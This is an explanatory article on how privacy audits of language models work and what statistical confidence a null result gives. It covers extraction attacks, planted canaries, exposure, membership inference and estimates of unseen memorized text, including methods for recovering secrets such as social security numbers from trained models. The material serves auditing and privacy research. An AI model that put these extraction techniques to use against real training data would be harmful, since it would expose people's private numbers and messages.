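# How much statistical evidence audits can give that a language model does not leak memorized secrets

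## What does an audit for memorized secrets test?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, some of which contains identity numbers, phone numbers, passwords and other things that their owners never meant to publish. A trained model can sometimes reproduce these strings exactly. An audit for memorized secrets tests for this failure by running a fixed procedure on the model and looking for signs that private training text can be recovered from it. An audit that detects no leak has a null result, which is hard to interpret because the model may hold no secrets or the audit may be too weak to find them.

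Most of what follows uses one example, in which an employee emails the payroll office "my social security number is", followed by nine digits. Years later, the company trains a writing assistant on its old email, including this message. The number is now a secret, meaning a private string in the training data that the model should not reveal. Can a colleague get the digits by typing the same opening words, and how could anyone show that this is impossible?

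### How training changes the probability of a string

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same output every time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different outputs.

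*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines the generation probability of a string as the product of each token's probability given the prompt and all earlier tokens in the string. The result depends on both the prompt and the sampling method.

Suppose that each of the nine digits is one token. If a model never trained on the email, nothing favors one digit over another, so it gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1 and the full number about 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that each token of the training text becomes more probable after the words before it. Most of this is ordinary learning, because patterns in one email also appear in others. A random number has no such patterns, so the model can predict it better only by storing something about it. If training raises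 the probability of each correct digit to 0.8, the full number has a probability of 0.8⁹, about 13%, and a colleague who samples ten replies will probably see it. If training raises each digit only to 0.3, the full number has a probability of about 1 in 51,000. Hardly anyone would come across it by accident, but it is still nearly 20,000 times as probable as it would be by chance.

Both cases are memorization, which means that the model gives a training sequence a higher probability than general predictability explains. The comparison with general predictability is needed because, as Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Secret Sharer*, any decent model of English should give "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Extraction is narrower than memorization and means getting the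 model to output the memorized sequence.

The payroll example is plausible. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. Given the sentence up to the first few digits, the model completed the rest. They then planted "The random number is 281265017" in the same news text, trained a new model and computed the probability of all one billion nine-digit numbers. The planted number was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it in a single digit. Although the model had memorized the number, greedy decoding, the simplest way to try to extract it, would have failed because the most probable digit straight after "The random number is" was 0. The researchers also trained models on real emails from the energy company Enron, one for each sender, and recovered three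 of ten credit card and social security numbers.

### Three kinds of audit

In an extraction audit, the auditor tries to get the model to output a secret, as an attacker would. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, in which the auditor splits a training passage in two and prompts the model with the first part. The auditor counts a success if the output matches the second part exactly, usually after one attempt with greedy decoding. For the payroll email, the prompt is "my social security number is", and success means all nine digits are correct. Such a success is easy to interpret because a model is very unlikely to produce nine random digits correctly by chance. But the auditor has to know the secrets beforehand to recognize them.

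Canary audits get round this by planting artificial secrets, each with a random part, in the training data. The auditor then knows what went in, how often and at what point in training, as Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. Some of their canaries are emails that end in a four-digit code. The auditor can also compare the planted code with all the codes that could have been drawn but weren't, since they have exactly the same form. The usual measure is exposure, which is how many bits closer the model brings an attacker to guessing the random part. It is less certain how far canary results apply to real records. Carlini and colleagues recommend canaries very unlike the rest of the data for approximating the worst case, while *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) notes that canaries closer to the private data may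 do more to reassure people that records like theirs are safe.

Membership inference tests only whether a record was in the training data (a member) or not (a non-member). The auditor computes a score for the record, in the simplest case how well the model predicts its text, and flags the record as a member if the score is high enough. Strong attacks first train other models, called reference models, on different subsets of data to learn what the score looks like with and without the record. This takes a lot of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. A correct guess about the payroll email shows that the message left a trace in the model, but it does not reveal the number, because whoever runs the test must already have the full email.

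A model can show signs of having trained on a secret without reproducing it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the data for four models and tested whether membership scores could identify the ones that the models would later reproduce. One recent score separated members from non-members almost perfectly in some of their other tests, but it ranked an extracted value above an unextracted one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A good result on one kind of audit therefore does not guarantee a good result on another.

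### What the auditor can see and change

An auditor who can only type prompts and read replies has to estimate the payroll number's probability by counting how often it appears. With access to token probabilities, the auditor can calculate it directly by feeding in the sentence with the true number in place, reading off nine probabilities and multiplying them. A probability of 1 in 51,000 is then as easy to measure as one of 13%. With access to the weights, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal computations or train it further. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The paper is about dangerous capabilities rather than privacy, but its main argument, that deeper access helps evaluators miss less, applies here too.

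Only an auditor who controls training can plant canaries, or set records aside at random so that they are certain to be non-members. An outsider who receives the finished model can do neither, even with access to its weights. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), which concerns a training method with a built-in privacy guarantee, also distinguishes auditors by whether they see the weights throughout training or only at the end, and by whether they design a canary by editing the raw input or by targeting the adjustment it would cause to the model during training. The same paper criticizes privacy researchers for using "black-box" and "white-box" inconsistently. Carlini and colleagues call an attacker who sees output probabilities black-box, while Charnock and colleagues would call the same attacker grey-box. It is therefore safer to state what the auditor could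 see and control than to rely on these labels.

Auditors often have more access to the model than any likely attacker. A null result is therefore more informative, since fewer leaks can go undetected. But an auditor may also find memorized text that no ordinary user could extract.

### False alarms, missed leaks and confidence

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the evidence has to overturn. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses the null hypothesis that the document was not in the training data. If the payroll number's digits are random and the model never trained on the email, the true number is equally likely to have any rank when the billion possibilities are sorted by probability. An auditor who flags any number in the top 1% will then wrongly flag 1% of the numbers that the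 model never trained on. That share is the false-positive rate (FPR). The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of numbers the model did train on that the test correctly flags.

Most private text does not have a billion equally likely alternatives. To test such text, auditors need matched controls, which are non-members that resemble the tested records in every respect except that the model was not trained on them. For the payroll email, the controls might be similar messages that other employees wrote after the company collected its training data.

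Power is the probability that a test detects a leak of a stated size when that leak exists. The weaker of the two leaks above has a generation probability of 1 in 51,000. An auditor who samples 1,000 replies has about a 2% chance of seeing the number at least once, so the power is about 2% and a null result is almost no evidence against the leak. With 150,000 replies, the power is about 95%. An auditor who can read token probabilities can use the top-1% test, which always detects this leak. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 51,000 strings can each have a probability of 1 in 51,000 or more. The payroll number must therefore rank in the top 51,000 of a billion, which is well within the top 1%.

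A low false-positive rate protects developers from false accusations, but it doesn't help the employee, who is worried about a leak that the test misses. Cooper and colleagues fix the false-positive rate of their own test in advance, and they write that a sequence that fails to clear the threshold "is *not* evidence against memorization", because another prompt or another score might have revealed it.

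Audits of many secrets also have to account for chance in which secrets are sampled. Suppose the old email contains thousands of identity numbers, and an auditor picks 1,000 at random and tries to extract each by the same procedure. If five come out, the share in the sample is 0.5%, but another sample could give a different share. A 95% confidence level means that the auditor's method of calculation gives a true statement in at least 95% of such audits. Here the method shows that at least about 0.2% of all the numbers are extractable. If none come out, it gives an upper bound of about 0.3%, because if 0.3% of all the numbers were extractable, a random sample of 1,000 would miss every one of them only about 5% of the time. Five extracted numbers prove that the model leaks, however the auditor chose them. The upper bound is valid only if the sample was random, and it limits only what this one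 procedure would extract.

### Four claims that a null result might support

Suppose the company announces that its assistant has passed a privacy audit. It could mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. This procedure did not extract these secrets.
2. The extractable share of a defined population of secrets is below x.
3. No attack of a defined class succeeds.
4. No one can extract anything.

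The question from here on is which of these claims each kind of evidence can support.

A report that a procedure extracted nothing describes only the tests that were run. When Noor and colleagues trained their models with DP-SGD, which limits the influence of each record and adds random noise, they recorded no extraction in 9,600 tests. They warn that extraction may still be possible, since stronger prompts or more attempts might succeed. The 9,600 tests also cover only 800 different values, each tried on twelve trained models. Small changes in procedure can also matter a lot. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that models that could copy a code from the input during training showed almost no memorization of it afterwards, while models that had to produce the same kind of code without seeing it in the input memorized it after far fewer repetitions.

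To estimate what share of a population's secrets a model leaks, the auditor must define the population and test a random sample from it. The result describes the group as a whole. If 100,000 people each have a number in the training data, an upper bound of 0.3% means that up to 300 of those numbers could still leak, and the employee in the payroll example can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

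An auditor can check some small classes of attack completely. For one prompt and one sampling method, the generation probability is the chance that any given attempt produces the secret. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ different fifty-token prompts, too many for an auditor to try. A claim about a class that large needs a mathematical argument. The best-known candidate is differential privacy, a proven limit on how much one unit of training data can change the probability of any result of training.

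The claim that "no one can extract anything" is broader still. It covers secrets that nobody listed, attacks that nobody has invented, and attackers who don't use prompts. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) uses "reconstruction" to mean obtaining a copy of training data from a model by any means, and an engineer with a copy of the weights has many ways to try. Someone who already knows seven of the nine payroll digits also has an advantage, though a smaller one. Only a hundred candidates remain for the other two digits, and even a slightly higher probability on the right pair would help.

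## What does it show when many attempts extract nothing?

An auditor who reports that a million attempts extracted nothing may have tried a million secrets once each or one secret a million times. The first audit shows how common extractable secrets are in the training data, while the second shows how likely the model is to output that one secret. The arithmetic is almost the same for both, so it is easy to mistake one conclusion for the other.

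### Many secrets, one attempt each

Suppose that a fixed procedure, such as greedy decoding from the 50 tokens before each secret, can extract a share q of the secrets in some population. A secret drawn at random then survives the test with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all survive with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. An auditor who finds nothing wants the largest q that is still reasonably compatible with that result. At 95% confidence, this is the q at which n misses in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

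(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q. The bound is therefore close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. With 30 draws, the exact bound is 9.5% and the approximation is 10%. With 1,000 draws, the difference is negligible. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The binomial distribution gives similar bounds when an audit finds something. After k finds, the upper bound is the share at which k or fewer finds would happen 5% of the time, and the lower bound is the share at which k or more finds would happen 5% of the time. A single find raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. In the earlier example of five finds among 1,000 secrets, the upper bound is about 1.05%.

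Suppose an auditor draws one million random sequences from a training corpus and extracts none. The extractable share is then below about 3 in a million. If the corpus holds ten billion such sequences, about 30,000 could still be extractable, and they could be the ones that matter most. For example, if the corpus contains exactly 30,000 identity numbers and the model leaks all of them, a random sample of a million sequences would include three of these numbers on average, and none about 5% of the time. An auditor worried about identity numbers does much better to sample only from them. If a thousand random draws from those 30,000 produced no extractions, the number that leak would be below about 90.

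Sampling also can't lower the bound to zero. If only one sequence in the corpus is extractable, the auditor must test 95% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The bound requires independent draws as well as a random sample. Noor and colleagues' 9,600 tests without an extraction would give a bound of 0.03% if each test were an independent draw. But if the twelve models behave alike, only the 800 different values count as independent draws, and the bound is closer to 0.4%. The procedure also has to stay fixed. If the auditor changes the prompt halfway through, neither prompt has been tested the full n times.

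The meaning of q also depends on how the software picks tokens. Under greedy decoding, a secret either always comes out or never does, so the bound limits the share of extractable secrets. Under random sampling, one attempt per secret limits only the average generation probability. If a million secrets are tried once each and none comes out, the result is equally compatible with a model that always outputs 3 in a million of its secrets and never the others, and with a model that has a 3 in a million chance of generating each secret on each attempt. In the second case, an attacker who made a million attempts at any one secret would extract it about 95% of the time.

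### Many attempts at one secret

Let g be the probability that one attempt generates a particular secret, for a fixed prompt and sampling method. One attempt misses with probability 1 − g, and n independent attempts all miss with probability (1 − g)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the secret at least once is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. Attempts are independent if each starts over from the same prompt, but not if they are successive replies in one conversation.

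If g is 0.00001, 1,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing the secret, while a million attempts will almost certainly produce it. The table shows how quickly the number of attempts needed grows as g falls.

| Generation probability | Chance of seeing the secret in 1,000 attempts | Chance in 1 million attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 3,000 |
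| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 99.995% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9.5% | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3 billion |

The last row is the probability a model assigns to nine random digits that were not in its training data. The rule of three applies here too, so a thousand failed attempts show only that g is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

Hayes and colleagues, in their work on probabilistic extraction, turned this formula into a measure that they call (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A training sequence meets the definition if n independent attempts, each prompted with the text that preceded it in training, produce it at least once with probability p or more. Solving for the number of attempts gives

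n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − g)

For g = 0.00001, an attacker who makes about 69,000 attempts has a probability p = 0.5 of extracting the secret at least once. The auditor can set n to the number of attempts an attacker could make, and p to the risk the secret's owner would tolerate. Repeated attempts are a realistic threat because an attacker can often check phone numbers or card numbers elsewhere to find the right one among many wrong ones.

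One of their examples shows that a single greedy attempt can miss a memorized passage. They prompted Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, with the first 50 tokens of a training passage. For the first 36 tokens of the continuation, the model's most probable token was the correct one. The next correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding produced a different token and never returned to the original text. When they sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step instead, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole continuation, or about one in six.

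The researchers then tested extraction on 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the 50-token continuations, but 9.04% were extractable with enough attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Developers commonly report the greedy rate when they release a model, but for both models greedy decoding missed more than four-fifths of what repeated sampling could extract.

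The greedy rate can also overstate leakage. If an email counts as extracted only when the attacker has at least an even chance of recovering it, the smaller model's extraction rate reaches the greedy rate only after about 17 attempts. A service that limits each user to a few attempts may therefore leak less than the greedy rate suggests. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same dataset, but under repeated sampling GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every n and p compared.

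With so many attempts, a model might produce a string it never memorized. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the 2.8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 emails from a spam collection outside its training data. At p = 0.9 and 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails counted as extractable, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The spam emails came from a different source, so they were not matched controls, but a gap this large is hard to explain without memorization.

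### Reading the probability instead of sampling

An auditor with access to token probabilities can calculate the chance of extraction instead of making 300,000 attempts. As in the payroll example, one pass of the model over the prompt and the true secret gives the probability of each token in the secret. The auditor adjusts these probabilities for the sampling rule, then multiplies them to get g. If the software samples from the 40 most probable tokens, the auditor sets all other probabilities at each position to zero and rescales the 40 so that they sum to one. The formula above then gives the chance of extraction for any number of attempts.

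Hayes and colleagues compared this calculation with actual sampling. They used Pythia 6.9B to generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. The same pass also gives results for other sampling rules, and for other ways of dividing the passage into prompt and secret, with almost no extra computation.

The calculation gives a probability of extraction even when no attempt succeeds, but only for one prompt and one sampling rule. Under the 40-token rule, about 9,000 of the 10,000 Enron continuations had a generation probability of exactly zero, because at least one correct token fell outside the top 40. No number of attempts under that rule would produce them, which is why the 2.8-billion-parameter model's extraction rate stopped rising at about 9%. Sampling from all tokens gave every continuation some chance of appearing.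 A user who can change the sampling settings therefore has a small chance of extracting text that the 40-token rule would never produce.

The number also covers only one exact string. The payroll number would be just as exposed if it came out with spaces instead of hyphens, or after a few introductory words. The probability of the exact string is therefore only a lower bound on the probability that the secret appears in some form. To get the full probability, the auditor would have to add up the probabilities of all the acceptable variants. For a nine-digit number, a short list of formats may cover most of them. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 1.6 million strings differ from the original in one token, and more than a trillion differ in two. Hayes and colleagues found no one-pass formula for such near matches and suggest estimating their probability by sampling,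 which brings back the problem of rare events.

The one-pass method also does not work for every type of language model. Diffusion language models start from a text with hidden positions and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. The probability of recovering a string depends on the order in which the model fills the positions. Because this order can vary at random, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) average this probability over several trials in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. In their experiments, models that filled in fewer tokens per step were more likely to reproduce training text exactly, so a null result with a few large steps may not hold for many small ones.

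### Estimating how much memorized text has not appeared

The methods so far require a list of secrets. An auditor can also let the model write freely, compare the output with the training data and collect whatever matches. The number of matches keeps rising as the model writes more, so the auditor needs to estimate how much memorized text has not yet appeared.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, describe how the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. A formula by the statisticians Good and Toulmin alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on) to predict that another two years of trapping would bring 75 new species.

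Good–Turing estimation, a closely related method, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. The estimate is the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once. The reason is that a randomly chosen observation, treated as the next to arrive, would be new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the sample.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, applied this to memorized text. They had nine open models write a billion tokens each and looked for 50-token strings that also occurred in the training data. To predict what a much longer run would find, they used Good–Turing estimates to simulate the next observation, added it to the sample and repeated the process. They rejected a simpler method, in which ecologists mark the fish they catch and count how many marked ones turn up in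 a second catch. That method works only if every fish is equally easy to catch. Models output some memorized strings far more often than others, so it would seriously undercount them.

Even so, the prediction was far too low. GPT-Neo 6B produced about 590,000 different memorized strings in its first billion tokens, and the method predicted a total of about 3.6 million. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million. After a billion tokens, both the raw count and the prediction were also higher for Pythia 1.4B than for GPT-Neo 6B, but further output showed that GPT-Neo had memorized more. Nasr and colleagues treat these predictions as lower bounds. For ChatGPT, from which they had far less data, the method gave at least 1.5 million strings. They advise against using that figure, and estimate that the true number is probably in the hundreds of millions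 if the count grows with output as it did for GPT-Neo.

These errors occur because strings rare enough to be absent from the sample leave almost no trace in the counts. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that the number of unseen types can be predicted reliably, whatever their frequencies, only for further samples up to roughly log n times as large as the original n observations. The natural logarithm of a billion is about 21, whereas Nasr and colleagues' longer run was 500 times as large as the first. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a smoothed version of the method to what language models know but have not yet output, and extrapolates by a factor of 100 from samples of about 100,000. That is also well outside the range where the worst-case guarantee is useful.

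Good–Turing estimation is even less informative after a null result. If no memorized string has appeared, none has appeared exactly once, so the estimated probability of unseen strings is zero. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, at 95% confidence and with a million observations, allows this estimate to be off by about half a percentage point. That margin is far too wide for a secret with a generation probability of 1 in 100,000, and the rule of three gives a much tighter bound.

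A better estimator would not remove the difficulty. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can estimate the total probability of unseen outcomes to any desired relative accuracy for every possible distribution. The proof constructs pairs of distributions that sometimes produce identical samples, even though the probability of something new is 40% higher in one than in the other. The theorem doesn't rule out rough estimates, and Good–Turing works when rare outcomes are plentiful enough. But the auditor has to assume that the model's memorized strings follow such a pattern, and can't check that assumption using a sample that contains no memorized strings.

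### Extrapolating from the highest probabilities

Even when no attempt extracts a secret, token probabilities show how likely the model is to produce it, which could be one in a million or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such probabilities to predict failures in samples much larger than the one tested. Its experiments covered harmful outputs rather than memorized secrets, but the method carries over in principle.

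The researchers measure the probability that each of several hundred prompts produces the harmful output, and keep the ten highest values. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that if g is the highest probability among n prompts, −log(−log g) should rise linearly with log n. The researchers fit a line to the ten points and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

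This simplified example uses secrets instead of prompts. Suppose an auditor measures the generation probabilities of 1,000 secrets, and the highest is 10⁻⁶ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁸. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% multiplies the exponent by three-quarters, from −8 to −6. If the pattern continues, the most exposed of 10,000 secrets has a probability of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 1 in 32,000. The probability rises to about 1 in 2,400 among 100,000 secrets and about 1 in 340 among a million. None of the 1,000 measured secrets would be likely to appear in 10,000 attempts, but under this forecast the most exposed secret in a population of 100,000 or more would be.

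In Jones and colleagues' tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the measured values on the same scale, was too low 72% of the time. The forecasting method is therefore useful for deciding where to look harder, but it doesn't give an upper bound with a stated confidence. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and always drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. They also warn that a forecast based on ten values is sensitive to which prompts are in the sample.

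The method can fail badly if the population contains a rare group that the sample missed. Schwarzer (2026) showed this mathematically in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven language models, the forecast underestimated the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts for secrets probably have the same problem. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they occurred in the training data. If most identity numbers occur once and a handful occur hundreds of times, a sample of 1,000 may contain none of the repeated ones, and a line fitted to that sample would give little warning of them. Mossel and Ohannessian extend their impossibility result to this situation, showing that without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, no method can reliably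 estimate the chance of exceeding the highest value so far.

Auditors can reduce the problem by oversampling the cases most likely to fail and then correcting for the imbalance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes this for failures that occur about once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of responses that consume extreme amounts of computing resources, which are also too rare to sample directly. Its estimates hold for a stated distribution of prompts. An auditor testing for memorized secrets could sort them by how often they occur in the training data and test the most repeated ones separately. This requires access to the training data and helps only with risk factors the auditor already knows about.

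## How do planted canaries measure memorization?

A sample of real secrets can easily miss the few that occur hundreds of times in the training data. With canaries, the auditor decides how often each secret occurs. Nobody knows what probability the model would have assigned to a real phone number if it had never trained on it, but with canaries the auditor can also estimate this, using the random values they didn't draw.

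### Planting a secret and ranking it

The procedure that Carlini and colleagues introduced in *The Secret Sharer* has five steps:

1. Choose a format, which is a fixed text with gaps, such as "The random number is" followed by nine gaps for digits. The set of all possible fillings is called R, and here it has a billion members.
2. Draw one filling at random, with every member of R equally likely.
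3. Insert the completed sentence into the training data a set number of times. Auditors usually plant several canaries, some once and others hundreds or thousands of times, to see how memorization grows with repetition.
4. Train a test model on this data with the same settings as the final model.
5. Compute the model's probability for every filling in R and sort them from most to least probable. The position of the true value is its rank.

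Exposure puts the rank on a logarithmic scale:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

Each extra bit halves the number of candidates an attacker has to try when guessing in the model's order. For a nine-digit number, log₂|R| is about 29.9, so the true value has an exposure of 29.9 bits if it ranks first, about 10 bits if it ranks millionth and 0 if it ranks last. If it ranks 500 millionth, its exposure is 1 bit and the model is no help, because an attacker without the model would also need about 500 million guesses on average. Carlini and colleagues derived exposure from the ratio of the guesses needed without the model to the guesses needed with it, then dropped a constant of one bit to simplify the formula.

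The highest possible exposure depends on the size of R, so values from different formats aren't directly comparable. An exposure of 13.3 bits is the maximum for a four-digit code and means an attacker's first guess would be right, but for a nine-digit number it still leaves about 100,000 candidates.

Carlini and colleagues report that the exact choice of format made little difference in practice, but results in an appendix to the same paper suggest that format can matter. After ten passes through the training data, a plain string of digits had an average exposure of 6.1 bits, and a string with dashes between the digits had 11.1. That five-bit gap is a 32-fold difference in rank. An auditor worried about social security numbers should therefore write the canaries with dashes if employees write the numbers that way.

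### Estimating exposure without ranking everything

Computing a billion probabilities is feasible for a small model, but larger sets quickly become impractical. Carlini and colleagues estimated that ranking all 16-digit credit card numbers would take one graphics processor 4,100 years. They proposed two approximations, which *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists as the standard options.

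The simpler method is to rank the true value against a random sample of alternatives. If 5% of the sample is at least as probable as the true value, the estimated exposure is −log₂(0.05), or 4.3 bits. This works well for weakly memorized canaries but badly for strongly memorized ones. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 alternatives and the true value is more probable than all of them. It ranks first of 1,001, which gives an estimated exposure of about 10 bits, but the same result could easily occur if it ranked 500,000th among all billion numbers. By the rule of three, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of the alternatives rank higher. That could still be up to three million numbers, so the test establishes an exposure of only 8.4 bits. Showing 20 bits with the same confidence would require sampling about three million alternatives, and showing that the true value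 ranks first would require testing every alternative.

The other approximation replaces the missing alternatives with a curve. The auditor converts each sampled probability to its negative base-2 logarithm, called log-perplexity, which is lower for more probable strings. The auditor then fits a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to these values and calculates the fraction of the curve's area that lies below the canary's log-perplexity. If that fraction is one-billionth, the estimated exposure is about 30 bits.

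Carlini and colleagues compared the fitted curve with the log-perplexities of all billion numbers in one experiment and found an almost perfect match. A formal test on a million values detected no difference, but they point out that such a test can only reject a curve, not confirm it. Their test is also most sensitive in the middle of a distribution, whereas a high exposure estimate depends on the far tail, beyond every alternative in the sample. An error there could change the estimate by several bits and still be too small for any test to detect.

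The estimate also has no upper limit, so a nine-digit number can have an estimated exposure of 35 bits even though the true maximum is 29.9. Carlini and colleagues consider this useful because it distinguishes a canary that barely ranks first from one that ranks first by a wide margin.

### Could the rank be luck?

A canary that the model has not memorized can still rank high by luck, but the probability of this is easy to calculate. Like the payroll number in a model that never trained on it, such a canary is equally likely to have any rank. An exposure of at least t bits requires a position in the top 1/2ᵗ of the list. Therefore

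P(exposure ≥ t) ≤ 2⁻ᵗ

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove an equivalent result for people who want to show in court that a developer used their work. For example, a news publisher could add a random nine-digit identifier to each article and later check where a model ranks it among the other possible identifiers. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, but the identifier has to be drawn uniformly at random and must not have influenced anything else in the training data. In their example of breaking the second condition, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list. A model that never trained on the novels would still rank "Harry Potter" above "Leo Osborne", because many other web pages mention Harry. Canaries should therefore be strings that nobody would quote.

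For a single canary, an exposure above 4.3 bits is enough to reject "no memorization" at the 5% level, since 2⁻⁴·³ is about 0.05. Testing several canaries together is more sensitive. Without memorization, a canary's rank divided by |R|, called U here, is close to uniform between 0 and 1, so its exposure, −log₂U, approximately follows an exponential distribution. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) reports that this distribution has a mean of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, and a median of 1 bit, and that a quarter of canaries exceed 2 bits. An average exposure of 1.4 bits is therefore not evidence of memorization.

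For 20 canaries, the threshold comes from the distribution of a sum. If each exposure is exponential with mean 1/ln 2 and they are independent, then 2 ln 2 times their sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 40 degrees of freedom. That distribution exceeds 55.76 only 5% of the time. The threshold for the mean is therefore

55.76 / (20 × 2 ln 2) ≈ 2.0 bits

The same calculation gives 2.6 bits for five canaries and 1.7 bits for 100. All the canaries can share one training run. If the model has memorized none of them, their ranks depend only on the auditor's separate random draws, so the ranks are independent.

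The mean can hide an uneven result. If 19 canaries average 1.44 bits and one nine-digit canary reaches the maximum of 29.9, the overall mean is 2.9 bits, which could also result from slight memorization of all 20. Jagielski prefers the median because outliers affect it less, but here the median would stay near 1 bit and miss the one clearly memorized canary. The auditor could instead test the highest exposure. Without memorization, the highest of 20 exceeds 8.6 bits only 5% of the time. Choosing between these tests after seeing the results would raise the false-positive rate, so the auditor has to choose beforehand.

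Even a small sample of alternatives can reveal memorization, although it can't show that a nine-digit secret is extractable. Against 19 random alternatives, an unmemorized canary has a one in 20 chance of ranking first. *TRAP* (2026) ranks each secret against at most 63 alternatives, which limits exposure to 6 bits. Its secrets are real values from the training text, and the alternatives are other real values of the same type. Because the secrets were not drawn at random for the test, the 2⁻ᵗ bound holds only to the extent that the alternatives are good controls.

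Experiments agree with the theory. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the exposure of 72 codes in models not trained on them. For one model, the median was 1.10 bits and the middle half ran from 0.45 to 2.29 bits. Under the exponential distribution, the median would be 1 bit and the middle half would run from 0.42 to 2 bits.

### From detection to extraction

Evidence that a model has memorized something can be very strong even when the secret is still hard to extract. Twenty canaries would have a mean exposure of 3 bits by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 audits. But a nine-digit number with 3 bits of exposure ranks 125-millionth among all possible nine-digit numbers, so an attacker guessing in rank order would try nearly 125 million wrong numbers first.

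| Exposure | Chance of at least this much without memorization | Rank of a nine-digit secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | 500 million |
| 3 bits | 12.5% | 125 million |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 980,000 |
| 20 bits | 1 in a million | 950 |
| 29.9 bits | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A secret's rank also limits how often the model can output it. If 125 million numbers are at least as probable as the true one, its probability of being generated cannot exceed 1 in 125 million with the same prompt and unmodified sampling. High exposure, however, does not guarantee that the model will generate the secret. If the true number has a probability of three in a billion and every other nine-digit number has about one in a billion, the true number ranks first, with an exposure of 29.9 bits, yet the model would almost never output it. Exposure depends only on how many alternatives rank ahead of the canary, so an exposure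 of 10 bits does not mean the canary is 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative, although Carlini and colleagues sometimes describe it that way.

To check that high exposure has practical consequences, they wrote a search program that finds the most probable number without computing the probabilities of all billion candidates. It builds numbers digit by digit, always extending the most probable partial number on its list. Adding a digit can never raise a number's probability, so the first complete number to reach the top of the list is the most probable one. For a fully memorized nine-digit canary, the search took about 100,000 steps.

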